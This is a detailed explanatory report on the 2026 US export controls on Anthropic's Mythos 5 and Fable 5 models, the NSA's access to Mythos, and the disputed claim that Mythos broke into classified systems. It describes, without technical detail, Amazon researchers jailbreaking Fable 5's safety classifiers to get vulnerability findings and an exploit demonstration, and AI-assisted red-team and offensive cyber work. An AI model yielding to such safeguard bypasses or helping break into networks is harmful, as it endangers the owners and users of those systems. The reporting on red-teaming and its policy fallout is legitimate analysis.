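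The "prior arrangements" in DiMolfetta's article suggest that the NSA had another way to get Mythos. One candidate is Wiles's approval, which The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* describes as authority for the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's blacklist. Another is the arrangement that the Financial Times reported in early June, in which about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises that report, which linked the model to attacks on foreign networks. Anthropic set up Glasswing for defensive work, so it is hard to see how it could have covered such attacks.

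If the agency had two routes, that would explain why only parts of it lost access. Teams that depended on Glasswing would have lost Mythos, while teams with a direct arrangement would have kept an older version. Officials who spoke to the Times for its August article referred to "versions" of Mythos on an experimental basis, and they could have been describing such an arrangement. But the export controls had ended six weeks earlier, so their comments are weak evidence about June. No one has publicly linked a particular group of NSA staff to either route.

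Everyone at the NSA who got Mythos 5 from Anthropic's own service probably lost it on the evening of June 12, regardless of when they received formal notice. Some of the agency could probably still use Mythos Preview. The red teams' access is less certain, because Joshi's official may have been talking about one model or both.

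## Why did the administration impose the limits?

The official reason was national security, particularly the risk from foreign military intelligence services. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no specific details. Six days later, the government had still offered no official explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*.

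Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest answer on the record when he testified to a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests advanced models. He also described the order as a step towards objective standards for reviewing such models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

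Almost everything more specific comes from unnamed officials, from Anthropic, or from people who had talked to one side or the other.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first members of Project Glasswing. Just after Fable 5 was released on June 9, Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly reported the findings to Anthropic.

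Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

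At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that five other companies also found a workaround. Neither account names the companies, and Anthropic understood on June 12 that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the other callers may have been passing on concerns rather than separate discoveries. Several people familiar with the discussions thought Jassy's message had the most influence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

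The administration and Anthropic agree that this finding prompted the order, but they disagree about how serious the finding was. An official gave it as the reason on the night of June 12, and Anthropic gave the same account on June 30.

Amazon's finding does not by itself explain why the order covered Mythos 5, the model that parts of the NSA lost access to. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but approved users of Mythos 5 had no such safeguards to bypass. Officials may not have drawn this distinction. The official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that another company had claimed to jailbreak "Mythos". The two products share an underlying model, so officials could easily have treated them as one danger.

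### Did the NSA confirm it?

A senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, which gave the government what it regarded as proof. Politico reported this, according to the entertainment site We Got This Covered, and the official had an interest in defending the order. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the claim some indirect support. In it, a US official says that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the problem needed attention, but does not say which agency ran them or whether they came before the order.

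The New York Times reported that NSA officials had no part in the decision on Friday, June 12. This and the Politico claim can both be true, because the agency's specialists could have checked the technique without anyone asking its leaders whether to pull the models.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued that the results were harmless. Even a firm confirmation from the NSA would therefore do little to settle the dispute if the agency only repeated Amazon's steps and got the same output.

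### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. For the single exploit, every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. It named Kimi, two OpenAI models and five older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability that they could already get from a Chinese company.

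The company also argued that Amazon's researchers had reached only what it calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. By this account, they had obtained only routine defensive work.

People without Anthropic's obvious interest in this conclusion reached similar ones. Several officials told the Times that Amazon's written account was misleading, and the newspaper added that GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models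 are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it published cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as minor and previously known. Easy flaws are a poor test of the difference between a strong model and a weak one, because both will find them. The comparisons therefore show that the report was weak evidence of danger, but not that the bypass was harmless in every use. An official could reasonably have worried that the same technique, used on software nobody had examined closely, would reveal more of what Fable 5 could do.

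Kessler rested the government's case on CAISI's opinion. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary and not a statement by CAISI. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first fixes after the order inadequate. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one weakness that the government wants fixed.

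The Times's report that the Commerce Department's review and testing of Fable 5 had revealed no significant concerns is harder to explain. CAISI may have revised its assessment after Amazon's report, or Kessler may have been thinking of the underlying model's power, which Anthropic itself advertised, rather than the safeguards around it.

### SK Telecom

Officials had considered export controls on Anthropic before Amazon called. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the administration had approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos Long*, which summarises a Washington Post report, these organisations already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company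 that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

The Post relied on two anonymous White House officials, as The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* points out. Gizmodo gave another reason for caution, which is that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, and the story moved attention from Amazon's call to Anthropic's conduct. But the central fact does not depend on the Post, because a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm and that Anthropic quickly did so. WIRED later identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier.

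The two sides differ over whether the government made a threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says that it first threatened export controls at this point, after learning that Mythos had gone to an entity with "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party". A source close to Anthropic says in the same article that the company revoked access without any such threat, and WIRED's account agrees. The Post reports that officials considered controls but held off once Anthropic had cut off the carrier. If officials discussed the idea only among themselves, both sides could be honestly describing what they knew.

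SK Telecom denied the charge, saying there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China" and that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts. It now does very little business in China, with about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven employees. Its ties were once larger. SK Telecom formed a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004 and later held about 6.6% of that company, a stake it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It still lists an interest in the venture worth roughly $17 million. Its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy.

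If the parent company was the problem, though, it would be odd to target only the carrier. The chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received Mythos in the same expansion, but Tom's Hardware mentions no demand to remove it. Anthropic also did not treat SK Telecom as a danger afterwards. On June 17 it signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named the carrier among its local partners.

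The unapproved organisations may have bothered officials as much as the carrier did. Officials had approved 111 organisations and then learned of about 50 they had not approved, which would shake their confidence in Anthropic's vetting even if all 50 were harmless. The Post reported that the episode damaged trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies.

The SK Telecom affair is still an unlikely direct cause of the limits. Anthropic had dealt with it before June 12. SK Telecom's access also predated Mythos 5, so the carrier must have had Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. A government acting mainly to prevent a repeat would have started with the model SK Telecom had used.

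### Reports of a China-linked group

Albergotti reported on June 13 that the White House had acted partly on suspicions that "a China-linked group" had accessed Mythos. He cited one unnamed source and wrote that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it got in, or how the White House found out.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Nolan's summary says the group used the same jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's published story does not say this. By June 26, Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) stated that the reason for the order was access by a China-linked group, without citing a source or using the word "suspected".

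This is probably a less detailed account of the SK Telecom affair. Gizmodo read it that way after the Post published its story. In both accounts, an organisation with alleged Chinese ties had access to Mythos, and the White House was angry about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. That statement doesn't rule out an earlier conversation about a Korean carrier.

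A separate intrusion remains possible, because "group" is an odd word for a phone company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that outsiders used information from a data breach to get into the restricted model in April, but it does not connect them to China. Without a second source or a named organisation, there is no good reason to count a Chinese intrusion as an additional cause.

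### Did the NSA's own tests cause the order?

A popular theory is that the NSA's red team frightened the government into acting. It spread after Senator Mark Warner said on June 11 that Mythos had broken into almost all US classified systems. The article *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* describes a test on June 11 as a key trigger, but it may confuse the date of the test with the date of Warner's remark, and so wrongly imply that the order followed overnight.

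Two pieces of evidence give the theory some indirect support. On June 12 an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its "national security apparatus", perhaps within a few weeks. An official who had just learned how easily Mythos got into government networks might well say that. The Post also reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the release of Fable 5. If so, the agency helped argue for a measure that then left some of its own staff without the model.

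But neither report mentions the red team's results, and the officials who explained the order to reporters cited the jailbreak, SK Telecom and Anthropic's attitude. The NSA's testers had also probably done most of their work with Mythos Preview, which the order did not restrict. The tests may still have mattered indirectly, because an official who knew what Mythos had done to American networks would have taken a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than Moussouris did.

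### The officials' case against Anthropic

Officials defending the order talked at least as much about the company's behaviour as about the flaw. The best-known account came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the administration who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He wrote on X on June 13 that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks said the government then imposed the controls reluctantly.

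Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way around the model's safeguards minor. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public on the ground that it was dangerous. But it holds only if the bypass unlocked the dangerous capabilities, which is disputed. Sacks's information was also secondhand. He presented his account as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government.

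Unnamed officials gave much the same account. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue", and another blamed a "lack of seriousness". A senior official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They say there was no retreat, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything.

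Part of the quarrel may have been over what "fix" meant. In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the disclosed findings either benign or minor and argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Officials who wanted the model taken down within hours could have heard that as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was discussing the evidence.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order of June 2, in which President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the order's first test. Anthropic replied that it had received explicit approval to release the model. A source close to the company made the weaker claim to Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several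 times and the government did not object. By either account, officials knew the release was coming. They later learned of Amazon's finding and Anthropic's response to it.

Kessler's testimony suggests that the administration also came to value the order as a warning. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He said this a month later, so his answer is better evidence of how officials used the episode than of why they acted on June 12.

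### Did the old feud play a part?

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it already disliked. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal asked in Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* whether the order was about Anthropic or about every American frontier model. Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

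The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI received no such order, even though GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. This is a coherent policy if the concern is a model's full power, but it fits poorly with a case built on Amazon's report, which described things that weaker models could also do. Officials also used some political language, complaining to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Hegseth's boast on June 13 shows his satisfaction but does not establish that he had a role in the decision.

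However, revenge seems an unlikely motive, because the officials at the centre of the order had recently been mending relations with Anthropic. Bessent had worked with Susie Wiles to re-engage the company after the Pentagon dispute, and White House and intelligence officials had been advancing a classified contract between it and the NSA. OpenAI also limited public access to its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after discussions with the administration, as five Democratic senators noted in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3. OpenAI's case was milder, but it suggests that the government was worried about more than one company.

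The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. They asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how it would apply the same standard to every developer. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the administration treated Anthropic worse than it would have treated a company it liked more.

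The feud most likely mattered because it affected how much officials trusted Anthropic. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one official told Axios. "Now those people are questioning that." Officials with such doubts would be quick to see an argument about evidence as defiance.

### How the causes probably combined

Amazon's report is by far the most likely trigger, since the order came a day later and both sides name it. The SK Telecom affair is well supported as background. It had already led officials to consider export controls by the time Jassy called. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarising WIRED, gives the two together as the reason the White House lost confidence in Anthropic. The calls on June 12 then went badly, and Trump approved the controls.

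A US official's account of a phone call helps explain why an order about foreign nationals followed a finding about safeguards. The official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter, having realised that it would in effect take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is accurate, the rule about foreign nationals was a means of getting Fable 5 off the market, and the shutdown for Americans was intended. In that case, the cut-off at the NSA resulted from what Lutnick wanted, whether or not he had the agency in mind.

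## What was the NSA using Mythos for?

Reporters have linked the NSA's use of Mythos to testing the government's own networks, looking for flaws in Microsoft software, and preparing to break into foreign networks. The first reports of the Microsoft and foreign-network work appeared before Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, so they concern Mythos Preview. Nobody has reported what the agency did with Mythos 5 in the three days before Anthropic switched it off.

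### The April report

Axios first reported on Sunday, April 19, citing two sources, that the NSA had Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was unclear what the agency was using the model for. Axios could say only that other organisations with the model mostly used it to scan their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts, however, said that they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute.

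Two days before the story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of Mythos. Sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. The NSA, a Pentagon agency, was already using the model while the White House was still discussing its use elsewhere in the government.

Later articles guessed at what the Axios story had left out. In *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, Curry (2026) wrote on May 1 that earlier reporting had described the NSA scanning its own systems, but Axios had said this only of other organisations. Curry repeated the claim in TechRepublic in June, describing the scans as the first step, followed by work on Microsoft software and then offensive work. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* also says that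 the agency "is believed" to have scanned its own systems.

The guess was roughly right. On June 23 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to test Mythos on sensitive government systems, KIRO 7 reported. The timing of those tests is unclear, so there is little evidence that they came before the work on Microsoft software.

### Microsoft software

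Bloomberg reported on April 30 that the NSA was using Mythos to find security flaws in Microsoft's products, according to DigitalToday. The agency was comparing the model with other tools it used and was impressed by its speed and efficiency in early trials. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them, Curry noted.

Mythos's value to the NSA depended a good deal on whether the flaws it found were new. It saved the agency's specialists time if it mainly rediscovered flaws they had already found, but gave the agency something it did not have before if it found flaws they had missed. A comparison with older tools may well have started with known flaws, because testers need to know what a tool should find.

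Microsoft was an obvious place to look for flaws. It makes the most widely used operating system for personal computers, and American and foreign governments both depend on its software. A serious flaw in that software endangers American offices and is a possible way into foreign ones.

### The same flaw, reported or kept

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for managing and sharing documents. It can tell Microsoft, which sends customers a fix. Everyone who installs the fix is safer, including foreign governments the NSA might want to spy on. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to get into foreign networks, which leaves American customers exposed to anyone else who finds it.

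The search for flaws is the same for defence and offence, and the choice between them comes afterwards, so Bloomberg's report does not show what the Microsoft work was for. The government has a procedure for making that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier accused the NSA of keeping too many flaws secret in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016), written after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published NSA hacking tools that relied on undisclosed flaws. No one has said publicly whether the NSA reported anything it found with Mythos to Microsoft.

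Meanwhile, Microsoft was using the same model to search its own code for flaws. In an April post, Microsoft (2026) said that recent models could find vulnerabilities almost as well as experienced human researchers, and that it expected to fix more flaws before they put customers at risk. According to internal records that ProPublica later obtained, about 50 Microsoft employees had Mythos Preview, and in April alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint. Across the company's popular products, it found hundreds in those two categories, most of which Microsoft had not fixed by mid-May. On July 14 the company released fixes for more than 600 flaws, a record.

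This probably made secrets harder to keep. Two organisations that use the same model to search the same software are likely to find many of the same flaws, and once Microsoft fixed a flaw, the NSA could no longer use it against anyone who had installed the update. The overlap may have been smaller if the NSA lacked Microsoft's source code, which Microsoft's engineers could search directly.

The fixes also took time, and Microsoft began with the flaws it considered most dangerous, leaving roughly 300 "moderate" ones in SharePoint for later. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four minor flaws used together can be as serious as one major flaw. Mythos is good at finding such combinations, so an agency with the model could find uses for flaws that Microsoft had put off fixing.

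### Anthropic's engineers inside the agency

In the first week of June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into other people's networks. The newspaper called them "forward-deployed" engineers, a term for a supplier's staff who work alongside a customer. As Ferreira recounted, their job was to adapt the model to what the report called "specialized applications".

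*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had two sources familiar with the arrangement, although CPO Magazine mentions only one. The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only setting up and customising the model. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment.

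Other outlets described this differently. Semafor wrote that the agency was reportedly using Mythos for hacking, whereas TechRepublic wrote that it had begun exploring offensive use. TechRepublic's weaker claim is safer, because the sources described an agency preparing the model for offensive work and an expectation that it would be useful, which is not evidence that anyone had yet used it to enter a foreign network. In August, The New York Times went further and reported a search for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks, but it did not say that the agency had broken in.

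Secrecy could explain why people who knew about the engineers did not know about operations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that governments tightly compartmentalise offensive programmes because exposure could cause diplomatic trouble. He added that contractors with security clearances had always worked beside the operators in such programmes. Krell was speaking from general experience, not knowledge of this arrangement.

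Mythos Preview's test results suggest why the NSA would want help with it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no earlier model could complete, Paganini reported. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Carrying out a full attack is closer to what the NSA's offensive teams do than listing software flaws is, although a simulated network is easier to attack than a defended one whose owners are watching for intruders.

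### Was Anthropic being inconsistent?

When the Financial Times story appeared, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon while Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside a Pentagon agency. Critics saw Anthropic as privately helping the military after publicly taking an ethical stand against it.

This criticism misreads the lawsuit. Anthropic was challenging a label that stopped the military from buying its products, and it had never refused military customers. It had refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and breaking into a Chinese or Iranian network is neither. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* makes this point, noting that the company's demands had always been about protecting US citizens. CPO Magazine likewise argues that Anthropic had not necessarily compromised its principles, because the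 NSA mainly spies on foreign adversaries.

The defence depends on the NSA using the model only on foreign targets. A contract being prepared at the time reportedly barred the model's use to process Americans' data, but outsiders cannot check what happens on a classified network.

A better criticism concerns Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos. The company had kept the model from the public because attackers could misuse it, and had promoted Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders. Small Wars Journal (2026), which covers military affairs, wrote that the company's position "appears at odds with its quiet cooperation with Fort Meade", the NSA's headquarters. Paganini asked why a model too risky for a security researcher to download was acceptable at a spy agency, when nobody had confirmed that its use there had a legal framework or congressional oversight.

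A person close to Anthropic argued to the Financial Times that building a good defence first requires building a good attack, and that America's adversaries will develop such tools anyway. The argument has some merit. A company can consistently think a tool too dangerous for the public but acceptable for its own government, as arms makers do. Defenders also learn from realistic attacks, which is why organisations have red teams. But the argument justifies testing American networks better than it justifies spying on foreign ones. If the NSA kept a flaw secret to use it abroad, the defenders whom Glasswing was meant to help would not have received the fix.

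The NSA's director had told Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the network tests. It is not known whether the committee also knew about the engineers or the offensive work.

The Pentagon's position was harder to defend than Anthropic's. The department's lawyers argued that Anthropic could build its objections into a model without the department noticing. If officials believed this, it was strange to let the company's engineers customise that model inside the country's largest signals intelligence agency. Krell attributed this to intelligence officials valuing the tool far more than the public label suggested.

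### How the NSA was able to use a banned supplier

The NSA needed both the government's permission to use Anthropic's products and a supply of the model from Anthropic.

In March, a Pentagon memo allowed any unit to apply for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic if it submitted a plan for managing the risks, according to LexisNexis. Paganini writes that the NSA had an explicit exemption, but it is unclear when the agency got it or whether it used this procedure. Wiles's approval, reported in May, was a second form of permission. The NSA could not readily switch to OpenAI, even apart from the shortage of new chips on classified networks. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement with the company, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

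The NSA reportedly got the model itself through Project Glasswing, and perhaps also through a direct arrangement that covered the engineers' work. Each kind of access depended on a different party. The last column below is inferred from how each arrangement worked.

| Basis for access | Reported by | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the Pentagon's ban | Paganini | The Pentagon |
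| Approval by Susie Wiles | The New York Times | The White House |
| Membership of Project Glasswing | Axios | Anthropic |
| Direct work with Anthropic's engineers | The Financial Times | Anthropic or the NSA |

The June 12 order stopped the supply of Mythos 5 but did not change the NSA's permission. Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, so neither an exemption from the Pentagon's ban nor the approval from Wiles could restore access. Anthropic could still lawfully have supplied Mythos Preview, through Glasswing or directly.

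The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026), published the day after Defense One's story, says that the NSA "has been authorised to keep using Mythos on classified networks". This more likely refers to the approval from May than to a special exemption from the June 12 order, since the article mentions no newer decision.

If the offensive work ran under the direct arrangement, the people preparing to enter foreign networks may have kept an older version of the model while the red teams testing the government's own defences had no access. That would be an odd result for an order meant to protect national security, but no source has confirmed that the agency divided its access this way.

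## Did Mythos break into almost all US classified systems?

Mythos probably did not break into almost all US classified systems in the sense that most people understood. The claim rests on one remark by Senator Mark Warner, who was repeating what General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had said. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a testing exercise, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA has not published any results.

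### What Warner said

Warner made the remark on June 11 at a hearing about AI and the economy. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, so no NSA witness could confirm or correct him.

Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did it "not in weeks but in hours". He cited the head of the NSA and Cyber Command as his source. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* also quotes him thanking God that the model was Anthropic's and warning against relying on voluntary testing when another developer might have "a less ethical CEO".

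Warner had made the same argument eight days earlier, the day after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system at risk, FedScoop reported. His remark about classified systems was therefore part of an argument for mandatory testing. That gave him a reason to put it strongly, but it is no sign that he made it up.

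Rudd's own words are not public. Most outlets describe a private conversation, but Warner said only that Rudd "came and said" it, which would also fit a briefing to several senators. Rudd was also fairly new to the subject. He had spent his career in special operations, and the Senate confirmed him in March by 71 votes to 29, with some opponents objecting that he lacked experience in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026). The result probably went from the testers to Rudd and from him to Warner. "Found a way in", "found a flaw" and "broke in" mean different things to a tester, but either man could easily have confused them.

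### How a remark about a test became a breach

The Economist quoted Warner on June 14 in an article about the ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Few people noticed for about a week. Then social media users began sharing the quotation under captions such as "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although the NSA had confirmed nothing. The quotation does not include the word "test", so readers who saw nothing else could easily think it described a real attack.

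Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, tried to correct this on June 21. Straight Arrow News quoted him as writing that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". As "surely" indicates, Joshi was inferring this and did not claim to know how the test worked. The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented his guess as fact, reporting that testers had paired Mythos with other defensive tools in simulated conditions.

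That article also misdates the test to June 11, the date of the hearing. It confuses the supposed break-in with the jailbreak that Anthropic had called narrow, which Amazon found in Fable 5 and which had nothing to do with classified networks. These errors made the test look like the reason for the June 12 order, but there is little evidence that it was.

Some of the people debunking the story added details of their own. Virtual Uncle wrote that the NSA had used replicas of its classified networks, so the model might never have touched a live system. No official has said that the NSA used replicas. The official who spoke to the Associated Press described the targets as government computer systems, and the one who spoke to Joshi called them internal networks. Both descriptions sound more like live systems than replicas, but neither rules out replicas.

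Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told Straight Arrow News that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. In this case, the most useful corrections came even later, from officials.

### What the officials corrected

Joshi later passed on a US official's correction that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was a red-team test. Defense One's account of the post does not explain which part Warner got wrong. He may have misheard how many systems were involved, or taken the discovery of flaws for a successful break-in. He is less likely to have mistaken a test for a hostile attack, since he praised Anthropic at the same time.

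The official who spoke to the Associated Press on June 23 was more specific, distinguishing between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, according to KIRO 7's copy of the story. Suppose a tester discovers that a file server accepts file names longer than it has room to store. That is a vulnerability, and sending a very long name might crash the server. To break in, an attacker must devise a name that makes the server run the attacker's commands, which other defences may prevent. Finding the flaw could take an hour, while exploiting it could take a week or prove impossible.

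This correction was narrower than some outlets reported. The official said only that finding flaws within hours did not mean exploiting them within hours. Mythos may still have exploited them later, and Anthropic's own tests had already shown that Mythos Preview could turn flaws in Linux into a working exploit. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* therefore went too far in writing that Mythos had found flaws "rather than exploiting them". TechRadar also wrote that the model had identified vulnerabilities in nearly all classified systems, which combines the official's statement that it identified flaws with Warner's figure for how many systems were affected. The official mentioned only "certain vulnerabilities" and did not say what share of systems had them.

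Warner spoke on the record, but he was repeating someone else's account. The officials were anonymous and may have been the same person, and the government had an obvious interest in making its secret networks sound safe. Still, the official's version is more credible, because the official drew a distinction that Warner ignored and admitted something embarrassing.

Warner may have come to accept it. In a July 21 Senate speech on AI, he again called for mandatory testing and said that advanced models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities". His prepared text, in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), does not repeat the claim about classified systems, although it would have been his most striking example. He could also have dropped the claim because someone reminded him that the test was secret.

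### Why the starting point matters

The New York Times reportedly added that the red teams began inside systems cut off from the wider internet. If so, "broke into" is the wrong description, because the testers had already let Mythos in.

An inspector whom the guards let into an office building can find a weak lock on a fourth-floor door in minutes. A burglar would have to get past the fence, the guards and the front entrance to reach it. The inspector's report is accurate and the owner should replace the lock, but the report does not mean that anyone could walk in from the street and open that door.

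Classified networks depend heavily for their security on having no connection to the internet. An outsider needs another way in, such as an infected USB drive, tampered equipment or an employee's help. By the Times's account, the test did not measure whether Mythos could get in from outside.

Starting inside is still a normal way to run a test. Testers avoid weeks of work on the outer defences, and the owner learns how much damage an intruder could do once those defences fail, as they sometimes do. Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, copied a huge number of secret NSA documents before leaking them in 2013. A model that quickly finds weak points from inside a network would be very useful to someone like him, or to a foreign service that had recruited such a person, if they could run it there.

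### What the test does show

Even by the official's cautious account, an AI model found security flaws within hours in some of the systems the US government most wants to protect. That result is serious, and it is easy to believe because classified networks run a lot of ordinary commercial software, and Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

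The test is much weaker evidence that Mythos outperformed people. Virtual Uncle wrote that the model had compressed weeks of work into hours, but the only basis for this is Warner's phrase "not in weeks but in hours". Rudd may have been comparing Mythos with how long his own red teams usually take, or either he or Warner may have been speaking figuratively. Skilled human testers who start inside a network often find something quickly too, so measuring how much faster the model was would require a human team's time on the same systems.

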